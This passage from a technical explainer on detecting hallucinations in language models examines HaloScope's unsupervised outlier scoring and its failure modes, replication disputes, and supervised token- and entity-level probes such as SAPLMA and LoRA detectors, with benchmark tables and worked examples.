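Here $\langle \mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{v}\rangle$ is the projection of an answer's vector onto the direction $\mathbf{v}$, or how far the answer lies along it. Each later column is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the earlier ones. The diagonal entry $\sigma_j$, called a singular value, increases with the spread along $\mathbf{v}_j$. When the data are centred, this is the same calculation as principal component analysis.

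Every answer then gets a score from its squared projections on the top $k$ directions, weighted by the singular values:

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,\langle \mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{v}_j\rangle^2$$

An answer far from the average along the main directions gets a high score $\zeta_i$. Answers with $\zeta_i$ above a threshold $T$ go into a set of presumed hallucinations, and the others go into a set of presumed truths. Researchers call these guessed labels pseudo-labels.

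The last step trains a neural network with two layers, and 1,024 units between them, to tell the two sets apart. For a new answer the network produces a number $g$, and

$$S = \frac{e^{g}}{1+e^{g}}$$

is a truthfulness score between 0 and 1, so a hallucination detector would use $1 - S$. The user needs one answer and one hidden state from the model, with no resampling.

### A worked example

Suppose that five answers have the hidden states (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 0) and (4, 0). Their average is (0, 0), so centring doesn't change them. The squared first coordinates add up to 20, the squared second coordinates add up to 2, and the products of the two coordinates add up to 0. The direction of greatest spread is therefore (1, 0). With $k = 1$, the singular value multiplies every score by the same number. Without it, the scores are the squared first coordinates, which are 1, 1, 1, 1 and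 16. Any threshold between 1 and 16 flags only the fifth answer.

That is the right result if the fifth answer is the hallucination. Du and colleagues state in their conference slides that they assume true answers lie close to the average, and that the first direction points towards the hallucinations because they add most to the spread. Suppose instead that the first four answers are false and the fifth is the only true one. The vectors are the same, so the scores are too, and the method flags the true answer and passes four false ones. The AUROC of the scores drops from 1 to 0. A classifier trained on these pseudo-labels will learn to label true answers as hallucinations and hallucinations as true.

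How common the hallucinations are therefore matters a good deal. Take the simplest case, in which all true answers sit at one point along $\mathbf{v}_1$ and all hallucinated answers sit at another, a distance $D$ away. After centring, the true answers are at $-\pi D$ and the hallucinated ones at $(1-\pi)D$. Their squared projections are

$$\pi^2 D^2 \quad \text{and} \quad (1-\pi)^2 D^2$$

In the example, $\pi$ is 0.2 and $D$ is 5, so the two values are 1 and 16. If exactly half the answers are hallucinated, the two values are equal and the score can't separate true answers from hallucinated ones. If more than half are hallucinated, the true answers score higher.

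Because real hidden states are spread out rather than gathered at two points, false answers can still score higher when they are in the majority, if they are more scattered than the true ones. A model that gets most questions wrong still fits the assumption badly. Du and colleagues describe their setting as one in which most answers are true, but their headline result comes from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A 7-billion-parameter model may well get more than half of those questions wrong.

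The fifth answer could also stand out for a reason unrelated to truth, such as being the only long answer or the only one about chemistry. The decomposition does not distinguish truth from other properties that make hidden states differ.

### Results on four question sets

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope mainly on LLaMA-2-7b-chat and OPT-6.7b, two older open models from Meta. They took questions from TruthfulQA (817 questions), TriviaQA (9,960), CoQA (7,983) and the English part of TyDi QA (3,696). The models received a passage only with the CoQA and TyDi QA questions. The paper's main text calls TruthfulQA open-book, but the prompts for it in the appendix contain no passage. Du and colleagues used a quarter of each set for testing, 100 questions for validation, and the rest as the source of unlabelled answers.

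Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-2-7b-chat and then for OPT-6.7b. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is an earlier method that also learns from hidden states without truth labels. The CCS row gives results for a version that Du and colleagues trained on the model's own answers.

| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.568 / 0.591 | 0.721 / 0.695 | 0.695 / 0.702 | 0.785 / 0.640 |
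| Length-normalised entropy | 0.615 / 0.544 | 0.709 / 0.714 | 0.730 / 0.712 | 0.763 / 0.520 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 / 0.520 | 0.732 / 0.701 | 0.632 / 0.698 | 0.739 / 0.563 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.557 / 0.497 | 0.760 / 0.711 | 0.747 / 0.666 | 0.444 / 0.603 |
| EigenScore | 0.519 / 0.418 | 0.740 / 0.701 | 0.717 / 0.602 | 0.464 / 0.564 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.530 / 0.502 | 0.732 / 0.715 | 0.734 / 0.643 | 0.488 / 0.753 |
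| CCS, on the model's answers | 0.680 / 0.639 | 0.636 / 0.539 | 0.513 / 0.580 | 0.804 / 0.646 |
| HaloScope | 0.786 / 0.732 | 0.774 / 0.724 | 0.764 / 0.776 | 0.940 / 0.810 |

HaloScope has the highest AUROC in all eight comparisons, but its lead varies widely. With LLaMA, it beats the next best method by 0.107 on TruthfulQA and 0.137 on TyDi QA. On TriviaQA, it beats lexical similarity by only 0.014 with LLaMA (0.7740 to 0.7596) and SelfCheckGPT by 0.009 with OPT. The TriviaQA test set has about 2,500 questions, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly 0.02 either way in each AUROC, so HaloScope may be no better than those two methods at ranking trivia answers. It would still take much less computation, because both of them need ten extra answers per question.

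HaloScope did better with larger versions of the models. It scored 0.804 on TruthfulQA and 0.957 on TyDi QA with LLaMA-2-13b-chat, and 0.824 and 0.816 with OPT-13b. Du and colleagues also tested it on two other tasks with LLaMA-2-7b. HaloScope scored 0.794 on sentences from machine-written biographies, compared with 0.768 for CCS, and 0.758 on summaries, compared with 0.714.

### What each part of the method contributes

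Changing one part of HaloScope at a time shows which parts matter. These results are for LLaMA-2-7b-chat:

| Version | TruthfulQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|
| HaloScope as published | 0.786 | 0.940 |
| No weighting by singular values | 0.772 | 0.903 |
| Scores summed over all layers | 0.658 | 0.876 |
| Unlabelled answers sampled at temperature 0.5 | 0.766 | 0.937 |
| Pseudo-labels from CCS | 0.691 | 0.828 |
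| Pseudo-labels from semantic entropy | 0.660 | 0.771 |
| Pseudo-labels from SelfCheckGPT | 0.574 | 0.525 |

The choice of layer makes a large difference. Detection improves up to about layers 8 to 14 and then gets worse towards the end of the network. Du and colleagues attribute this decline to overconfidence in the final layers. A moderate number of directions works better than one. The trained classifier beats the raw score $\zeta_i$ on all four question sets.

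The last two rows help to separate the contributions of the pseudo-labels and the classifier. Semantic entropy alone has an AUROC of 0.622 on TruthfulQA, and a classifier trained on pseudo-labels from semantic entropy reaches 0.660. On TyDi QA, the AUROC rises from 0.739 to 0.771. SelfCheckGPT improves by similar amounts. Training a classifier on noisy pseudo-labels seems to add 0.03 or 0.04 to the AUROC, so most of HaloScope's lead must come from better pseudo-labels.

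HaloScope's results for OPT depend on where in the network the hidden states were taken from. For LLaMA, Du and colleagues used the output of each transformer block, which makes up one layer of the network. For OPT, they used a point inside the block because this worked better. They appear to have chosen it by comparing test results, since the figures in that comparison match those in the main table. With the block output, OPT's AUROC on TyDi QA would have been 0.757 instead of 0.810, only just above SelfCheckGPT's 0.753. On TruthfulQA it would have been 0.690, still higher than that of every rival method.

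To estimate an upper limit, Du and colleagues trained the classifier on the true labels of the same answers. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, this supervised version scored 0.8104, and HaloScope came impressively close at 0.7864. But the supervised score is the limit only for one kind of classifier trained on about 500 answers, and more labels or a better probe might raise it.

Du and colleagues also tested whether the directions $\mathbf{v}_j$ transfer between datasets. They computed the directions from TriviaQA answers, used them to score the unlabelled TruthfulQA answers, and trained a classifier on the resulting pseudo-labels. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.763, only 0.024 lower than with TruthfulQA's own directions. This is decent evidence that the directions reflect more than the topics of one question set. However, the test did not cover transfer of the classifier itself, which was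 still trained on TruthfulQA answers. If a user's customers start asking about something new, the classifier will have been trained on the old questions, and Du and colleagues concede that a drastic change of this kind hurts detection.

### The labels HaloScope does use

HaloScope trains on unlabelled answers, but Du and colleagues used labelled answers to 100 validation questions to set the layer, the number of directions $k$ and the threshold $T$. Their experiments needed no manual annotation because software compared the validation answers with reference answers that came with the datasets. A company with only chat logs has no reference answers, so people would have to check the 100 answers by hand.

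These labels are used for more than small adjustments to the method. LLaMA-2-7b has 32 layers, so trying every $k$ from 1 to 10 at each layer would give 320 ways to score the answers, even before choosing a threshold. Some of these may separate long answers from short ones, or history from science. With the validation labels, the user can pick a version that happens to separate true answers from false ones. If the assumption about outliers fails at one layer, the user can use the labels to choose another.

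Du and colleagues do not compare HaloScope with a simple probe trained directly on the 100 labelled answers. In *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 detectors, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that two supervised probes came close to their best performance on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled examples. They used a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and teacher-forced examples, so the figure may not apply here. But it suggests that HaloScope could save a few hundred labels rather than many thousands.

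Either way, HaloScope as tested is only nearly unsupervised.

### A small test set and a matching rule

The test set is a quarter of TruthfulQA, about 204 questions. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.79 on 204 answers, half of them hallucinated, is uncertain by about 0.06 either way. The gap of 0.024 between HaloScope and the supervised version is well inside that margin, so the test is too small to show whether HaloScope comes that close to supervised training.

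The experiment on the amount of unlabelled data gives a more direct sense of the noise:

| Unlabelled TruthfulQA answers | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, LLaMA-2-7b-chat | 0.733 | 0.761 | 0.756 | 0.730 | 0.755 | 0.786 |

Going from 100 answers to 400 made no difference to the score, while going from 500 to 512 added 0.031. Twelve more answers are unlikely to matter that much. The headline 0.786 is probably at the high end of results that vary by a few hundredths by chance, and about 0.75 may be a better guide to what a user would get. Du and colleagues instead interpret the results as a slight decline when there is less data.

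HaloScope's lead over the other detectors is more secure. With a different random split of the questions, it scored 0.764 on TruthfulQA, while the next-best detector, again CCS, scored 0.652.

The truth labels are also a weakness. Du and colleagues counted an answer as true if BLEURT, a trained measure of text similarity, scored it above 0.5 against the reference answer. When they repeated part of the experiment with Rouge-L instead, HaloScope still came first, but the other methods' scores changed a lot. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, perplexity's score fell from 0.568 to 0.426, and lexical similarity's rose from 0.557 to 0.678. HaloScope's lead over the nearest rival shrank from 0.107 to 0.064. The answers were the same in both cases, so these changes come entirely from the labelling rule.

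### Other substitutes for truth labels

HaloScope gets its training signal from outliers. Other methods look elsewhere for one.

CCS uses logic. It takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, for example "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France", and trains a classifier on their hidden states so that the two get opposite truth values:

$$p(x^+) = 1 - p(x^-)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a statement is true. This condition alone is too weak. A classifier that always returns 0.5 satisfies it, so the training must also push $p$ away from the middle. A classifier that detects the word "not" satisfies it as well, unless the method first removes that difference from the hidden states. And if $p$ fits the condition, so does $1-p$, which means that the user needs some outside hint to learn which end of the scale stands for "true".

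The original CCS trains on answers written by people. The version in the results table trains on the model's own answers, and it did better than the original in seven of eight comparisons. On CoQA with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, however, both were barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.502 for the original and 0.513 for the adapted version.

MIND (2024) trains a classifier on hidden states that it collects while the model generates text. In their version, Hussain and Kantarcioglu applied a threshold to entropy to get pseudo-labels, then trained a small neural network to predict these labels from the hidden states. Such a detector learns from the same uncertainty that token scores measure, so it can improve on those scores only if the hidden states help it smooth out errors in individual labels.

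Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, object that unsupervised detectors often learn from signals unrelated to factual correctness. The objection applies to HaloScope, since the direction of greatest spread could reflect many things other than correctness. Their method, IRIS, prompts the model to check carefully whether a statement is true. It then trains a probe on the hidden state from this check, using the model's uncertainty in its reply as the target. This target is a soft pseudo-label, a number between 0 and 1 that distinguishes a confident verdict from a hesitant one.

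The signal in IRIS is at least about truth, but it depends on the model's own judgement, so a false statement that the model confidently rates as true will enter the training data as true. Self-consistent errors expose the same weakness in sampling methods. Srey and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 3.1% when they tested the probe on a topic or dataset other than the one it was trained on. The drop was 2.1% after training on a set of simple true and false statements and about 3.6% after training on two harder sets. Small models benefited most, and with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, IRIS did 12% better than asking for a confidence rating. Like Du and colleagues, they had to choose a layer, but their tests did not clearly show which is best.

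A detector can also be trained on errors introduced deliberately. A method in *PARALLAX* corrupts a response, for example by swapping a name, changing a number or flipping a negation, then trains a network on the difference between the hidden states of the original and corrupted text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.57 for this method on RAGTruth and 0.68 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. For TruthfulQA, their main table gives 0.54, but an appendix gives 0.71 for what appears to be the same method. A more basic problem is that planted errors may produce quite different hidden states from the errors the model makes by itself.

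### Replications under the same name

At least three later papers use a detector called HaloScope as a baseline and report very different results for it. None of them seems to have tested exactly the published method.

| Source | What it calls HaloScope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Last token, chosen layer, projection score, two-layer classifier | 0.72–0.94 on four question sets, 7-billion-parameter models |
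| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Reconstruction error | 0.48–0.51 on five datasets, 0.67 on HaluBench |
| *SpanUQ* | Principal component analysis and logistic regression | 0.82 on average |
| Li and colleagues | Average over the answer's tokens, last layer by default, logistic regression | 0.57–0.61 on question answering, four models |

The results in *PARALLAX* look like a refutation. With Llama-3.3-70B, HaloScope scored 0.51 on TruthfulQA, where Du and colleagues had reported 0.786 with a far smaller model. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the method as scoring the reconstruction error of a truncated singular value decomposition, which is the part of a vector that the top $k$ directions fail to capture:

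$$r_i = \|\mathbf{f}_i\|^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle \mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{v}_j\rangle^2$$

HaloScope measures the part of an answer's embedding that the top $k$ directions capture, while reconstruction error measures the part they miss. In the worked example, the reconstruction errors with $k = 1$ are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The fifth answer, which HaloScope flags with a score of 16, has the lowest possible error. Describing HaloScope as a measure of reconstruction error also leaves out its trained classifier.

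The near-chance scores are weak evidence against the published method. The code may still differ from the description, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu mention an April 2026 re-run with "corrected official code" without making clear what it changed for HaloScope. They also write that HaloScope and four similar methods scored between 0.49 and 0.62 on HaluBench, but their table gives HaloScope 0.67. In four of their six datasets, exactly half the examples are hallucinated. By the calculation above, a projection score has the least signal to use at that mixture, so even a faithful copy of HaloScope might have scored poorly.

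The favourable result in *SpanUQ* (2026) is no better as a replication. Its version of HaloScope reduces the hidden states by principal component analysis, then fits a logistic regression on about 17,000 training examples. The description doesn't mention pseudo-labels. If the regression was trained on true labels, it was an ordinary supervised probe, and its average of 0.82 is not evidence about learning from unlabelled answers.

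The comparison by Li and colleagues is harder to dismiss because Du and Li, two of HaloScope's three authors, co-wrote it. It also includes three of the four original question sets among the eight it averages for question answering. The table gives those averages and, for reference, those of SAPLMA, a probe trained on true labels.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
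|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.592 | 0.566 |
| CCS | 0.555 | 0.538 | 0.582 | 0.617 |
| MIND | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

This code also differs from the original by averaging the hidden states over all the answer's tokens and using the last layer by default. Du and colleagues had found that late layers work worse than middle ones, so these changes could explain a good part of the fall. But Li and colleagues used labelled training answers to choose $k$ and to decide whether a high score should mean true or false, which protects against the reversal in the worked example, and HaloScope still did poorly. The newer models and the wider range of questions, some of them multiple-choice, may also have contributed.

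MIND did much better than HaloScope in this comparison, and it beat the supervised probe on two of the four models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got between 0.48 and 0.53 from their own version of MIND on five datasets, and 0.67 on HaluBench. Since they rebuilt the method with a simple entropy threshold, the conflicting results may again come from two different detectors.

For someone choosing a detector now, the most useful comparison is between HaloScope and perplexity, because perplexity needs no fitting, validation labels or hidden states. Du and colleagues found that HaloScope beat perplexity in all eight of their main tests. Li and colleagues grouped their 17 datasets into eight kinds of task, and found that perplexity beat HaloScope in 27 of the 32 pairings of task and model. MIND beat perplexity in 28 of the 32.

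## Training a detector to mark tokens

A detector trained on truth labels can learn directly which hidden states go with false statements, so it doesn't need HaloScope's assumption that hallucinations are the outliers. But somebody has to make the labels, and the detector will also learn any mistakes in them. Labels for single tokens are especially hard to make because the labeller has to decide where each error begins and ends.

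### SAPLMA: one label per statement

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced an early supervised probe called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). The language model processes a statement, and the user records the 4,096 numbers in the last token's hidden state at one chosen layer. A small neural network, with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, turns these numbers into a probability that the statement is true.

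The training data were 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For most topics, Azaria and Mitchell made the false statements by swapping in a value from another row of a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They tested the probe only on topics left out of its training. At the best layer, it classified 71% of statements correctly with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama-2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. The same probe trained on embeddings from BERT, an older and smaller language model, got 54%, so the wording alone revealed little about whether a statement was true.

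The probe also avoids a bias in raw sentence probabilities, which tend to be lower for longer text. OPT gave "Humans don't need water" a far higher probability than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", but SAPLMA gave the first sentence a truth score of 0.03 and the second 0.90.

The probe did worse on sentences that the model had written itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, of which 49% were true. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and the probe called about 70% of the sentences true. Using some labelled examples to set a higher threshold raised accuracy to 71%. The best layer was now the 28th instead of the 20th, which Azaria and Mitchell could not explain. GPT-4 got 84% when asked whether each sentence was true.

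A probe can therefore do well on tidy statements and still be a mediocre detector of a model's own errors. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests SAPLMA-type probes on altered versions of true and false statements and concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

SAPLMA also has a problem with long answers, because by the end of a paragraph the hidden state reflects both true and false statements. Azaria and Mitchell suggest subtracting the state recorded after the previous statement, but did not test this. More recent detectors instead score each token separately, which requires training text with the errors marked.

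### Errors marked by people

People can create training data for a detector by reading answers and highlighting what is wrong. RAGTruth, the collection that Snel and Oh used to compare the first and later tokens of an error, was made this way. It has 18,000 annotated answers from systems that work from retrieved documents, according to Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025).

In *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Vázquez and colleagues describe Mu-SHROOM, their competition in marking hallucinated text in 14 languages. They wrote a factual question for each of a few hundred Wikipedia pages and collected answers from 38 open models without giving them the pages. At least three annotators then compared each chosen answer with Wikipedia. They were told to highlight the fewest characters that would have to be changed or deleted to make the answer correct.

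Even with that rule, annotators disagreed about the boundaries. The organisers measured agreement by taking all the characters that anybody marked in an answer and averaging the share that each annotator marked. If one annotator marks "1869" and another marks "in 1869", they mark seven characters in all, counting the space. The first marks 4/7 of them and the second marks 7/7, so their agreement is 0.79.

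On the test answers, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.87 in Italian to 0.49 in English. Part of the gap arises because English had more annotators per answer, and a character that only one person marks lowers the score more in a larger group. When the organisers drew smaller groups at random, English agreement rose, but not enough to close the gap. A detector that perfectly learned one English annotator's marks would still lose points when scored against another's.

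The dataset also has more errors than ordinary chatbot output, because for each question the organisers picked an answer that seemed to contain hallucinations or something else worth annotating. A detector that marks everything will therefore score better on this dataset than on ordinary output, which affects the results below.

### Planted errors

Introducing errors into correct text takes less work, because the location of each error is already known. HaDes, a benchmark from 2022 for detecting hallucinated tokens without a reference text, uses artificially altered passages.

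Altering the text does not always make it false, though. Azaria and Mitchell had to draw again whenever the randomly chosen row contained the original value, and replacing "large" with "big" would change the text without adding an error. Planted errors may also differ from a model's own, for instance because a random replacement clashes with the rest of the sentence and is easy to spot. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) avoid planted errors, arguing that these cover too few of the ways models go wrong.

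Planted errors are more useful for checking other labels, since the right answer is known.

### Token-level precision, recall and F1

Let $I$ be the set of tokens that the labels mark as hallucinated and $\hat{I}$ the set that the detector marks. Then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|\hat{I} \cap I|}{|\hat{I}|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|\hat{I} \cap I|}{|I|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

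The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1869 and later served as president of the French Academy of Sciences" contains two errors. She was born in 1867 and was never president of the Academy. If each word counts as one token, the sentence has eight hallucinated tokens, which are "1869" and the seven words from "president" to "Sciences".

Suppose detector A marks the last six words and, wrongly, "Warsaw". Six of its seven marks are right, so its precision is 0.86. It finds six of the eight hallucinated tokens, so its recall is 0.75, and its F1 is 0.80. Yet it completely misses the wrong birth year, one of the two errors in the sentence.

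Detector B marks only "1869" and "president". Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.40, half of A's. Yet B found both errors and raised no false alarm, and it would be more useful than A to a person checking the sentence.

Token F1 gives a seven-word error seven times the weight of a one-word error, and the short errors are often the names, dates and numbers that matter most. A user who cares about whole errors also needs the share of errors in which the detector marked at least one token.

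Mu-SHROOM uses intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both the detector and the labels mark, divided by the number that either marks. For a single answer, it is tied to F1:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{I} \cap I|}{|\hat{I} \cup I|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

Counting words instead of characters, detector A has an IoU of 6/9, or 0.67. IoU therefore has the same bias towards long errors.

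### Reading the source and the answer together

For context-grounded answers, the standard trained detector is a token classifier. It joins the source text, the question and the answer into one sequence and runs them through a text encoder, a language model that lets every token draw on the text both before and after it. Each answer token $i$ then has a hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ that can reflect the source as well as the answer, and a last layer turns it into a probability of hallucination:

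$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Training adjusts the encoder along with $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, and counts mistakes only on the answer's tokens. If the source gives 1867 as Curie's birth year, the classifier can learn to raise the score of "1869" because the two dates conflict, even without any stored information about Curie. LettuceDetect, an open detector trained on RAGTruth, works this way. It needs no access to the model that wrote the answer, so it can check text from a commercial chatbot.

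Mu-SHROOM gives some idea of how much the source helps. Vázquez and colleagues supplied a baseline classifier that read the answer without any evidence, and it finished near the bottom. A team from Deloitte trained token classifiers that also read web-search results, and came first in French with an IoU of 0.64. The two systems differed in other ways too, so the evidence may not account for the whole gap. About half of the 2,618 submissions used retrieved text, and a randomly chosen submission that used it beat a randomly chosen one that didn't about 70% of the time. This association is strong, but it doesn't establish that retrieval caused the better results, because the teams reported their own methods and many submitted dozens of variants of one system.

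The competition scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), one of the teams, report in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3* what a system scores if it marks every character as hallucinated. The table compares this with the organisers' figures for the average and the best team. All figures are IoU on the test answers.

| Language | Marking everything | Average team | Best team |
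|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| English | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Spanish | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| French | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Swedish | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

In Chinese and Swedish, the average team did clearly worse than a rule that involves no detection. The best Swedish system improved on that rule by only 0.10, compared with 0.30 for the best English system, although their scores are similar. Even the best teams missed at least 20% of the hallucinated stretches.

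The competition also measured how well a system's scores rank characters, by correlating them with the share of annotators who marked each character. One English entry had a correlation of 0.42 but an IoU of 0.03. Its scores were informative, but its threshold was so badly set that the system found almost none of the errors.

Wastl and colleagues tried to mark tokens without training a classifier by extending sampling methods to single tokens. They sampled alternative answers, matched each token of the original with the most similar token in each alternative, and marked the original tokens whose median similarity was low. The method had a mean IoU of 0.41 over ten languages when the alternatives came from the model that wrote the answer, and 0.47 when they came from GPT-4o-mini. Marking the whole answer scored 0.38, and asking GPT-4o-mini to mark the errors scored 0.52.

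### Entity labels from web search

When no source text is provided, the labeller has to find one. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search as the labeller. They wanted a detector that scores tokens while the model is still writing, so they labelled entities rather than claims, because entities have clearer boundaries.

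The training prompts extend LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual answers, with about ten times as many new prompts on specialised topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases. For every answer, Claude picked out the entities, searched for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels both count as hallucinated. Claude sometimes annotated text that wasn't in the answer, so a program discarded any entity that did not appear there word for word.

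Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels against a human annotator's, and the two agreed on 84% of 50 entities. Because the sample is small, that figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. They also planted 904 errors in 100 reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors, and every error it missed was one it had not picked out as an entity. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

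When most entities are correct, those false flags make up a large share of the "hallucinated" labels. If 20 of 100 entities were wrong and Claude flagged all 20, it would also flag about 13 of the 80 correct ones, so roughly two in five "hallucinated" labels would be mistaken. Some of these mistakes are probably systematic. Obscure true facts are hard to find on the web, so Claude labels them "Insufficient Information" and they enter the data as hallucinations. A probe that learned to flag obscure facts would then score well on the test answers, because Claude labelled those too.

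### Linear probes and adapters

Obeso and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on these labels. The first, a linear probe, applies the formula for $p_i$ above to the hidden states of the model that writes the answer, at a layer 95% of the way through the network. It leaves the model unchanged and adds almost no computation. The second adds LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices inserted into the model's earlier layers, so that training can also change the hidden states. This improves detection but can change what the model writes.

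Training has to deal with labels that cover more text than the actual error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, yet every token has the label 1. The loss therefore combines a penalty for each token with a penalty for each entity's highest-scoring token:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \text{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

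Here $y_i$ and $y_s$ are the labels of token $i$ and entity $s$. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is 0. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. If the three tokens of a wrong date score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the token penalties are 2.30, 2.30 and 0.11, while the entity penalty is 0.11 because it uses only the highest score. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the detector first learns from every token and then concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each entity.

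In the tests, an entity's score is also the highest score among its tokens. The table gives AUROC first for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. HealthBench consists of medical questions and MATH of mathematics problems. Neither was used to train the probes.

| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.760 / 0.706 | 0.719 / 0.714 | 0.854 / 0.867 | 0.894 / 0.905 |
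| HealthBench, long answers | 0.651 / 0.645 | 0.654 / 0.604 | 0.856 / 0.873 | 0.896 / 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.902 / 0.812 | 0.910 / 0.810 | 0.918 / 0.948 | 0.965 / 0.983 |
| MATH, whole solutions | 0.714 / 0.780 | 0.852 / 0.793 | 0.845 / 0.864 | 0.885 / 0.875 |

The probes have a large lead on long answers, where even the linear probe beats semantic entropy by at least 0.13. The comparison is a little unfair to semantic entropy, which Obeso and colleagues had to adapt by cutting the answer off before each entity and sampling ten continuations. The model might continue with a different but equally true fact, which would raise the entropy. But perplexity requires no sampling, and it did just as badly on the medical answers.

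The TriviaQA scores are too optimistic because Obeso and colleagues asked each question five times and kept only those that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Removing the borderline cases helps explain why perplexity scored 0.90 here with the smaller model, compared with 0.70 to 0.73 on TriviaQA in the HaloScope experiments. Token entropy scored 0.938 with the smaller model and beat the linear probe.

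The labels for TriviaQA and MATH don't depend on Claude's web searches, so the good results on these datasets make it less likely that the probes learned only to imitate Claude's mistakes.

The probes perform less well in practice than their AUROC suggests. At a threshold that flags 10% of the correct entities in LongFact answers, the LoRA probe on the 70-billion-parameter model catches 72% of the hallucinated ones, compared with 65% for the linear probe and 39% for semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues also had the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token scored too high. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Declining improved accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also lost about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes are not reliable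 enough for production.

Asking the model to check its own sentences was not an adequate substitute for a trained detector. Self-checking had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and fine-tuning the model for this task barely helped.

The adapters' side effects seem manageable. Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. With a moderate penalty, the detector for Llama-3.1-8B still had an AUROC of 0.890 on LongFact, and a judge model rated the adapted model's answers above the original's 52.8% of the time.

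### Transfer between lengths and models

Short answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, but a probe trained on them can't replace one trained on long answers. On LongFact, the short-answer probe's AUROC was about 0.10 lower, regardless of how many short examples it was trained on. When tested on short answers, a probe trained on long answers trailed one trained on short answers by less than 0.05.

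Transfer between models worked better. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested each probe on text from the other four models. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on text from the probe's own model. The Mistral probe did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own.

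This result is compatible with the poor transfer of ordinary probes in Deng and colleagues' tests of CHORD, because those tests applied a classifier fitted to one model's hidden states to the hidden states of another. Here, each probe stays with the model it was trained on, and that model processes the other model's answer as teacher-forced text. A user could therefore attach a probe to an open model and run a commercial chatbot's answers through that model, which would take an extra pass.

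Probes on larger models detected more hallucinations, and text from larger models was harder to check. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small detector model may lack the knowledge needed to identify a large model's true statements. Larger models also had more adapter parameters, which could explain part of their advantage as detectors.

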